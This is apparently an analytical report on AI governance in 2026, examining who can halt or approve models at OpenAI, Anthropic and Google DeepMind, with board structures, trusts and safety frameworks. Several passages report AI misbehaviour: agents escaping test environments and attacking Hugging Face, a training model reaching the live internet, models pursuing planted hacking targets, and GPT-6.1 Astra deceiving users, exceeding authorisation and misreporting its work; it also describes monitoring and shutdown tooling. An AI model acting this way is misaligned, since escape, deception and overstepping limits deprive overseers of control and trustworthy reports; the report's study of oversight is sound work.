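In September 2026, a month before the deadline, Paul Christiano became the second director to sit only on the Foundation's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be a non-voting observer at the operating company. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

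From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of the models' answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models.

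He keeps his government job but will recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal protects the government from a conflict of interest, and he can still judge OpenAI's models as a member of the SSC. But the government loses one of its best-qualified evaluators for the work he was known for, including testing other companies' models.

Christiano, who sits on the committee that can halt OpenAI's releases, has publicly warned that AI could soon create a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control. Jordan News reported that he said the industry, including OpenAI, is not on a path that reduces this risk to an acceptable level. That view does not commit him to halting any particular model, since a release can add little to the danger even if the general direction is bad. He also has only one vote on the committee. But he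 can read the test results himself and does not depend on Altman for his job, and no member of the 2023 board had both of those advantages.

### A chief scientist without a vote

The Preparedness Framework gives the chief scientist no role. Pachocki could belong to the SAG or be the designated decision-maker, but only if Altman appointed him. As chief scientist, he has a large say over which models OpenAI tries to build, but no right under the rules to stop one.

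In his September 2026 essay, *An Alien Mind*, he called for voluntary slowdowns that would depend on how confident a company is that its systems are safe. Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive, who is his boss, makes that judgment and so decides whether to slow down. The SSC can disagree afterwards.

Sutskever had more formal power as chief scientist than Pachocki has. As a director, he could vote on who ran the company, had a right to information, and could talk to the outside directors as an equal. If Pachocki took a complaint about Altman to Kolter or Christiano, he would do so as Altman's employee.

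Sutskever's board seat was of limited use for stopping a model. He held one of six votes on a board that seldom dealt with single releases, and his only known vote against Altman was to remove him, which would be a drastic way to settle a disagreement over one training run. Pachocki has no vote, but he works every day with the people who plan those runs and may well have more influence on an ordinary decision. He and Glaese both spoke to the press about the slowdown of August 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes him describing "an incredible feeling of urgency", but neither of them said who had ordered the slowdown.

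### The pause in August

OpenAI's rules were first seriously tested in August 2026. The attack on Hugging Face the month before had shown that OpenAI's agents could escape their test environment. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from its latest tests that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

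OpenAI stopped all work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer and restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

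Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the pause caused significant costs and delays to research, and that the activity OpenAI now monitors requires an estimated 20% more computing. Glaese said that researchers would be unable to continue until their training runs met the new standard. OpenAI's announcements use "we" throughout and do not name any person or committee that decided to stop or to restart.

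It is also unclear whether OpenAI did everything its framework required. For Critical hacking ability, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough at that level. Some training and testing of Astra continued in August under the stricter controls. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but the update was not ready when Astra reached that level.

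In OpenAI's defence, it did not formally rate Astra as Critical until 1 September, and by then it had developed and tested new safeguards. However, its Frontier Governance Framework describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when the company could not rule this out. On this stricter reading, the instruction to halt applied from 7 August, and OpenAI carried out only part of it. Both readings are arguable, so it matters who interprets the rule. Under the framework, management does, and the SSC may object.

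The next decision was a more revealing test, because this time management wanted to go ahead. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model and that it would release the model soon, with access to the most advanced hacking abilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

The evidence for the safeguards was substantial. In tests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted targets that a model could attack instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Other protections would have to catch what Astra failed to refuse. Whether the safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk is a matter of judgement, and a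 second opinion from Kolter's committee would have been most valuable on this question. OpenAI published its conclusion as something "we believe", without mentioning the SAG, the SSC or Altman. Christiano did not join the committee until the following week.

### The pause in September

On 20 September a model in training exploited a mistake in OpenAI's network set-up to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a staff member began investigating three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported. Again, only the company, and no individual, is on record as making the decision.

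People far below Altman can stop a model in an emergency. Since August, serious alerts have gone to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity that caused it. The company has since built Control Room, a tool that can cut off a model's output in research within 35 seconds of a command to stop.

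These are the strongest powers that technical staff hold at OpenAI, but they cover only a narrow kind of case. An engineer can stop a model that seems to be breaking out of its test environment, but has no right to stop one that behaves well and that the engineer considers too dangerous to build. The 11-day halt went well beyond the run that had gone wrong, so someone senior presumably ordered it, and that person or someone above them could order the restart.

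### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In nuclear power, the operator writes the safety case and a regulator examines it. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, whereas a rule based on danger thresholds lets a company continue until tests show something alarming.

OpenAI published its first guidelines for such cases on 29 September 2026. They cover alignment, containment and monitoring during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. For example, developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and an alarm should page a staff member and automatically pause the run. The guidelines do not apply to internal use or public release. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was still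 working on a framework to turn its practices into rules.

By 18 November, OpenAI was saying it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. This would add a review before internal use, which checks that apply only at release do not cover.

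OpenAI's post does not specify who has to be convinced. It states that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG reviews every release in scope, so "may" could mean that some decisions now go through without it. The word could also be loose drafting, or reflect that the new reviews cover many small steps that never needed the SAG. If the researchers who want to continue a training run also accept the safety case for it, the process will add useful documentation but little independent control. The promised framework should settle this if it names the person who can refuse approval.

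### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Jain, the main person on record about the reasons, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them accurately what it had done. There was a trade-off, because a model that stops to ask permission too readily also gives up too easily, and GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than its predecessors.

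Researchers had raised the concerns during internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the blogger TheZvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. Altman said on CNBC that the decision to pull the model was part of the "normal course" of business and that the model would not have been good for users.

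This is the clearest public case of OpenAI withholding a finished model after its safety staff raised a problem. Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision to reporters, but that does not show whether Jain made it, recommended it or only agreed to speak about it. Under the framework, the final decision belonged to Altman or his designate, and his comments fit that.

The decision to hold the model back may not have been made under the framework. OpenAI sets danger levels for three abilities, and deceiving users and exceeding instructions are not among them, although both affect how far it can trust its safeguards. A model that misreports its own work is also a bad product, so even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might have held it back.

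OpenAI gave up something by holding the model back, but not a great deal. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and the company planned to train the same underlying model further. By November its website listed GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models and carried a safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra. TheZvi praised the decision and thought OpenAI could easily skip a version. The case is therefore good evidence that OpenAI listens to safety staff when their concerns match its commercial interests. A better test would be a model that worked well and that customers badly wanted, but that Jain's teams thought too dangerous to sell.

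### Has the committee ever overruled management?

There is no public evidence that the SSC has halted a release, reversed a decision or forced management to add a safeguard. The lack of evidence doesn't prove that the committee is useless or that management has always been right.

The committee may have had little to overrule, because management itself chose the cautious course in the August and September pauses and with GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee may also have changed decisions without a formal vote. If Kolter tells Altman that he is unhappy with a safeguard, and Altman delays a launch by a week to improve it, outsiders see only the delay. Altman might even drop a plan because he expects the committee to object. Boards often work this way, and a formal halt would suggest that the private conversation had failed.

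The committee may instead defer to management. Its members rely on information from the company they supervise, and most are also likely to sit on the operating company's board. They also know what happened to the directors who confronted Altman in 2023. Halting a product is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and this time the attorneys general's terms would support the directors. But if Altman resisted publicly, most of the staff might side with him again.

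Outsiders cannot yet tell these explanations apart, because OpenAI does not publish when the committee meets, what it asks for or how it votes. The best case to examine is GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model, which management wanted to release. OpenAI's explanation of the release does not mention the committee, but this is weak evidence that the committee did nothing. The explanation does not mention the SAG either, and the SAG very probably did review Astra, because reviewing such models is its main job. The outside evaluators who began work inside the company in November, under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, may eventually give the public a better view of its safeguards. To learn whether the directors ever disagreed with Altman, outsiders would need to see the SAG's recommendation on a model like Astra and the committee's response to it.

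## How much power do Anthropic's founders, its trust and its Responsible Scaling Officer have?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, is also its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). In that role, he and the chief executive jointly decide whether the company has assessed catastrophic risks well enough to go ahead, so on paper he can refuse. OpenAI's rules do not give any of its scientists this power. Kaplan is also one of the seven co-founders who together control most shareholder votes. The main check on the founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent body that elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and could, through them, have the chief executive dismissed.

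### Who approves what

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, sets out the company's rules on dangerous models. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The rules centre on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers the dangers of the company's models, the protections in place, and the reasons for thinking the benefits justify the remaining risk.

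Anthropic's experts draft the report and their colleagues criticise it. The draft and the criticisms then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Together they decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any training or release that depends on it may proceed. The policy has no rule for disagreements between them, but both must approve, so presumably either can refuse. The directors and trustees see the report, the decision and the internal criticisms only afterwards.

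The board and the trust must each approve the Risk Report only when a major part of Anthropic's argument for going ahead with a dangerous model is that it adds little to the total danger because rivals' models are just as dangerous. This is the trust's only direct veto over a safety decision. But Amodei and the RSO approve the report first, and the RSO interprets the policy, so they initially decide whether they need approval from the board and the trust.

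| Matter | Chief executive and RSO | Board | LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Approve | Receives it after approval | Receives it after approval |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals | Approve | Must also approve | Must also approve |
| Choice of outside reviewers | No named role | Gives advice | Must approve |
| Change to the RSP | Propose | Approves | Gives advice |

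The timing weakens the veto further. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release, and a report covers models already on sale, so the trustees may be reading about dangers weeks after customers began using the models. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it publishes a separate analysis, and the RSO has to approve the release. The rule on approval by the board and the trust covers only Risk Reports, so read literally, it would let Anthropic release a new model before either body had voted.

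The RSO also checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure that safety work gets enough resources, and receives reports of noncompliance. Only co-founders have held the post, Sam McCandlish first and Kaplan since October 2024, which makes the RSO hard to intimidate. Kaplan works under Amodei, but they have known each other for many years and each has one vote among the founders. Kaplan kept about 239 million shares, including options, after Anthropic's stock-market listing, according to Financial Express. They were worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. That wealth makes him freer to refuse approval, but the shares also give him a reason to grant it. Like the other six founders, he has promised to give away 80% of his stake, which reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. He also helps direct the research he has to judge.

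### What outside reviewers add

The RSP requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Below that level, Anthropic can choose whether to have a report reviewed, unless the trust asks for a review, which it has had the right to do since April 2026.

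Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and are free to publish their disagreements with it. They receive the report within a week of the directors and trustees receiving it and then have 30 days to comment, so their opinion will normally arrive after Amodei and Kaplan have decided. Anthropic hopes to finish these reviews earlier in future.

A reviewer cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a model. A critical review could embarrass the company, but it may be more useful to the trustees, who otherwise depend on management to understand the risks. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

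### Four seats and 50.1% of the votes

Anthropic told investors that its ownership structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the company's five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
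|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, the seven founders' joint company | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | None unless the law requires it | Yes |

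Four of the seven founders are enough to direct 50.1% of the vote, so they can fill the three board seats that the trust does not control even if the other three founders and every public investor vote against them. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the vote through their own Class A shares, which brings the seven founders' combined share to about 61%.

But the trust fills four seats, a majority of the board, and neither the 50.1% nor the 61% can change who holds them. If the founders want to release a model that the trust's four directors think is too dangerous, the board can forbid the release by four votes to three. The founders cannot appeal to the shareholders, who do not vote on releases. The founders also cannot sell the company or rewrite its charter by themselves, because Delaware law requires the board to approve either step before shareholders vote on it. They can, however, block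 a sale that the board wants.

However, the trust's majority is only one seat. If one of its directors sides with management, management wins the vote four to three. The trustees could replace that director, but they would first have to learn of the dispute, agree among themselves and find a successor. The model might be on sale by then.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust has no power to dismiss Amodei directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. To dismiss Amodei, they would have to rely on their four directors, the same number that voted to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI in 2023.

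That weekend, worried investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, by his own account in TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. That is less true now that the trust's appointees are a majority of the board. They became one in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted by Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics.

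Directors who dismissed Amodei would also face some of the pressures that defeated OpenAI's board. Amazon and Google have no vote, but they supply much of Anthropic's computing power and have large investments in the company. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts each company's stake at more than $100 billion. Staff might leave with Amodei, and at Anthropic they may also have a legal way to resist.

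### Could the founders overrule the trust?

The trust's Class T stock, which lets it choose directors, has no expiry date, but that gives the trustees little security if somebody else can rewrite the trust's terms. The original terms let a large enough majority of stockholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). This was meant to protect investors if the trustees behaved badly. The size of the majority required would increase over time as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

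Fortune (2026) reported in June on an academic paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

The listing seems to have moved this power from investors to insiders. The blogger TheZvi, who reviewed the prospectus in detail, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' role probably comes from Class E shares, whose holders vote on certain protections in the charter.

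How hard this would be depends on the majority required. If the founders needed two thirds of the general vote, for example, they would be about five percentage points short, and a modest number of employee shareholders could make up the difference. If Class E had to approve separately, the staff could collectively veto it.

Giving the staff this role has some advantages. Employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they pledge to charity, so the votes go to people who have given up part of their financial interest. They also know the models far better than public investors do. But they work for the founders, and in a dispute many would probably trust Amodei over trustees they hardly know. In a revolt like the one at OpenAI, employees might not need to threaten to leave, because they could vote with the founders to change the trust.

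### When founders leave

Founder LLC keeps its 50.1% majority as members leave. Each remaining founder has one vote, so three of five could direct that majority, or two of three. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, adds that some of the LLC's decisions need more than a simple majority.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the LLC's votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders. The seven founders cannot tie if they all vote yes or no. If one left, the remaining six could split evenly and public investors could settle the dispute, although the seven founders also own about 22% of Class A.

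Class F begins to lapse once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row. According to Libnanews, the company then waits another 450 days before taking the share back without payment. The last one or two founders might therefore keep the controlling vote for about a year and a half.

After that, Class A shareholders would elect the directors that the trust does not choose, and the trust would keep its majority. KSL reports that the board would also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes it slower to take over a company by replacing its directors. The trust would become most powerful once most of the people it was set up to supervise had left. For the next few years, when Anthropic expects AI to advance very quickly, the trust will share power with the founders.

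### The trustees and the safety committee

The trust's influence depends on whom it appoints and whether those people understand what management tells them. Anthropic's page *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company and expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Lichtenberg reported that the trust had four trustees in late October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

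Stubbs is the only scientist among the four current trustees, and none of them made their name in AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, did, but he left in 2024 and is now on OpenAI's safety committee. TheZvi calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and its current membership supports that view. People like Shah and Bernanke can probably tell when a chief executive is being evasive or a conflict of interest is becoming serious, but they are less likely to notice that a test measured the wrong thing.

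The board's safety and risk committee has the same gap. Its two members are Narasimhan, who trained as a doctor, and Chris Liddell, who was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors before he worked in the White House.

Narasimhan's experience is relevant because a drug company's chief executive regularly has to use uncertain evidence from his own scientists to decide whether a product is safe enough. But a regulator reviews the data on a drug before it goes on sale. Anthropic designs most of its tests itself, and the committee has no AI researcher who could tell it which tests are missing.

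Liddell's independence is slightly less clear than it was. Before the listing, Financial Express reported a proposal for him to buy about $3 million of Anthropic's shares. The stake would be tiny next to the founders' holdings, but it would give a member of the safety committee a personal interest in the share price.

The RSP gives this committee no separate role. Approvals under the policy belong to the full board, so the committee's influence over a model probably depends on what the other directors let it examine and whether they follow its advice.

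### The pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its best-known safety promise, which was not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy contained this promise. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, replaced it with one list of what Anthropic would do by itself and another of what it thought the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards went on the industry list, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

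Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If it stopped to build safeguards while less careful rivals carried on, it says, those rivals would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Kaplan made the same case to TIME that month, saying that it would not help anybody for Anthropic to stop training models and that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

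Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay, which covers only highly capable models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, until it has contained the risk as well as they have. Neither commitment applies when Anthropic is in a close race with a competitor that can't show this.

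Critics object that a promise to pause is most useful in that race, since a company hardly needs to bind itself to pause when pausing would not set it back. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read an early draft and told TIME that without a fixed point at which work must stop, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

Kaplan's argument against pausing alone is reasonable, but every leading company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause. OpenAI's exception for careless rivals at least requires OpenAI to remain more protective than they are. Anthropic made no such general promise, although it did promise to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

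Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Because it changed its promise beforehand, nobody will find out whether it would have kept the promise when doing so harmed the company. Its supporters can say that changing a promise openly in advance is more honest than breaking it under pressure.

The change is a useful test of Anthropic's governance because the people that governance was meant to restrain had to propose the change themselves. Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and the RSO, at the time Amodei and Kaplan, propose any change. The board then had to approve it and consult the trust, which had no veto. The trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the directors.

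The protections against investors made no difference here because two founders had themselves concluded, for competitive reasons, that the pledge was a mistake. Anthropic had built the protections on the assumption that outsiders would push for profit and the founders would resist.

The rewrite also changed what the RSO's approval means. Kaplan and Amodei previously had to find that the safeguards were adequate, but they now decide whether the benefits justify the risks, which leaves much more to their judgement. Kaplan kept his power to sign off, but fewer grounds would oblige him to use it.

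Anthropic has amended the policy four times since then. In early April it added that it might pause even when no written commitment required it to. An amendment at the end of the month gave the trust its right to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The trust's appointees had become a majority on the board two weeks earlier. The new directors may have pushed for the change, though management had to propose it.

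The July revision went in the other direction. Anthropic clarified that the threshold for automated research would not be crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other obstacles kept overall progress at a steady pace. It said it wanted the threshold to catch a dramatic acceleration, which it had found difficult to define. That is plausible, but the same threshold determines when outside review becomes compulsory and when the promises to delay apply. TheZvi reads the prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of Anthropic's business plan. Management therefore proposes where its own obligations should begin for the activity that matters most to the business.

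### After the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The founders' special share and the trust's majority now apply in a public company with a very large number of new owners.

Those owners cannot force a release or replace the founders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that the structure could lead to decisions against their short-, medium- or long-term financial interests. The best argument for the design is that most of the founders work on the technology every day, and impatient shareholders cannot vote them out for deciding that a model needs another six months of work.

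The structure does not reduce Anthropic's financial obligations. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with almost $70 billion due within a year. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive a pause. But during a long pause it would still have to pay for machines that earned much less, and this would put pressure on the founders however secure their voting power was.

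There is a strong case that management largely supervises itself on everyday decisions. Two founders approve the risk assessments and propose changes to the rules. A third, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board and sits on the committee that helps to choose directors. Anthropic evidently understands the danger of trusting insiders. It recommends that the industry adopt controls to stop employees, including the chief executive, from getting around the rules on using the most powerful models, but it has not promised to adopt these controls unconditionally itself.

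The argument is weaker in a crisis, because the trust's directors could outvote the founders and dismiss Dario Amodei, and public shareholders could not stop them. These directors have held a board majority only since April 2026, and there is no public case of them using it against management.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His promise went further than the RSP, which he administers, because it did not include the RSP's condition about competitors. Only the board can remove that condition from the RSP, on a proposal from Amodei and Kaplan.

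## How is authority divided at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Safe Superintelligence?

OpenAI's management answers to a charity's board, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no comparable body above management, so a scientist at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI who wants to stop a model has to persuade the people who run the parent company. Safe Superintelligence has not announced such a body either, but a scientist is in charge there.

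### DeepMind's bid for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. They asked for an ethics board as part of the sale. According to a 2019 investigation in *1843*, The Economist's magazine, they also signed an agreement with Google giving this board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. Google never announced the board's members, so outsiders could not judge whether it could use that control.

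The founders wanted more than this and negotiated with Google for years. According to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021) summarises The Wall Street Journal's reporting on their proposals. One was a partial spin-out from Google. Another was a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, which would have let DeepMind's directors turn down a profitable use of its research without justifying the decision to Alphabet's shareholders.

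DeepMind's founders had asked for the power to refuse Google, but Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021. Singh reported that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with in negotiations with Google. They had sold their shares, so they had no vote, and they depended on Google for money and computers. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. The founders could have left, but the company, its research and its contracts would have stayed with Google. Google had called AI the key to its future and spent billions on it, and its shareholders would have wanted to know why it was giving up control.

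Independence would have given someone outside Google's management a legal right to say no, but it might not have made DeepMind safer. The lab would still have needed another company's computers, and OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 how much power a supplier and investor can have without a vote on the board. A structure designed by the founders might also have left them answering to fewer people than they did inside Alphabet.

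Jeff Dean, then chief scientist at Google DeepMind, announced in August 2026 that he was leaving to start Discovery Loop, an independent public benefit corporation. Dean said the company might make decisions that were not purely in its own financial interests, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google will invest in the company and supply its computing, so Dean will still depend on Google.

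### Who approves a Gemini model?

The Launch Review forum approves Google DeepMind's model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Google describes what the forum does but not who sits on it, how it votes or whether its head can overrule the other members.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated to version 3.1 in April, contains the company's rules for dangerous models. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control. A model reaches a Critical Capability Level when it could cause severe harm without extra protection. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe.

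Once a model reaches either level, Google may release it only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. For a Critical level, that body must also review a safety case. As written, this is stronger than OpenAI's arrangement, where a release goes ahead unless the directors' safety committee intervenes. But the framework does not identify the reviewer, who could be Legg, a committee of lawyers or the executive who wants to release the model.

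For misuse risks, such as weapons and hacking, the approval covers external release but not internal use. For AI that can speed up research or evade oversight, it also covers high-risk internal use. Before Google trains a model further, the framework requires adequate security against theft or tampering, but it doesn't require anyone to find the safeguards on the model's use adequate. Google can meet the security requirement by matching the protection that others give to similar models. The unnamed body can also let a small group of trusted testers use a model before the usual assessment of its dangers.

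The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* required approval for "large scale" internal use of models that accelerate AI research. The current edition instead requires it for "high-risk" internal use. This is an improvement for small but dangerous experiments, which now need approval, but a very large deployment may not need it if staff judge their own project to be low-risk.

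When Google assesses the risk of misuse, it may consider that rivals already offer similarly capable models with few protections. Anthropic's board and trust must both approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on this kind of argument. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the same unnamed body that decides everything else also judges such arguments.

### The councils

Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a web page written before the August 2026 reorganisation, describes two safety bodies. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams involved. Its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice-president for responsibility. Legg led the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from very powerful systems.

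These councils may once have had to approve some safety decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind rule that when a model triggered an early warning, the company's response plan would need approval from bodies "such as" the two councils "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The rule let Google choose which of the three to ask. The one-paragraph governance section of version 3.1 names none of them and refers only to clearly defined responsibilities and "escalation procedures".

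A member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, criticised this section in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. They welcomed the lower danger levels and tighter security, but pointed out that the framework doesn't explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google could reasonably name the committees in a separate document, since committees change often and the policy is meant to last, but it would still have to publish that document.

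### Legg, Hassabis and Alphabet's board

Until August 2026, Hassabis ran the lab and could presumably have held back a Gemini model by telling his staff not to release it. He is now chair, advising Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, and working with Sundar Pichai on what Pichai and Hassabis call "strategic and global AGI matters". He would now have to persuade one of them to hold back a model. Pichai respects him and may well listen, but Pichai told staff when announcing the change that Google had to "accelerate", and Kavukcuoglu called for "absolute intention and velocity" in his own memo, Axios reported.

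*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several engineers feared Hassabis's move would break down the firewall between DeepMind and Google. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Both could be right, because DeepMind could be free to choose its research topics without having the right to refuse a product launch.

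Legg has been more outspoken than most people in his position. In September 2026 he warned that AI's abilities must not outrun safety controls, and called Dario Amodei's proposal to slow the release of frontier models "worth considering", according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He said this while launching the DeepMind Institute, which he leads with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. One of its first essays, by the DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, criticised OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a worrying decline in how much of its reasoning people can follow, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). The institute gives Google's safety researchers a public platform, which they have so far used to criticise a competitor's model. Publishing the same criticism of a Gemini model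 would be a better test of their freedom.

The AGI Futures Council is the clearest route from the lab to Alphabet's directors. According to Google, its members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board, and it makes recommendations to both on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including safety and security priorities. Directors can hear about a problem there before it reaches a formal board meeting. Google does not list stopping a release among the council's powers, and it has not announced whether Legg or Hassabis is a member.

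Alphabet's board oversees AI as part of its oversight of the whole company. Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) describes regular reports to the board from senior management and the committee that then handled audit and compliance. Alphabet (2026) told shareholders that it had created a separate Risk & Compliance Committee in October 2025 to focus on regulatory and operational risks.

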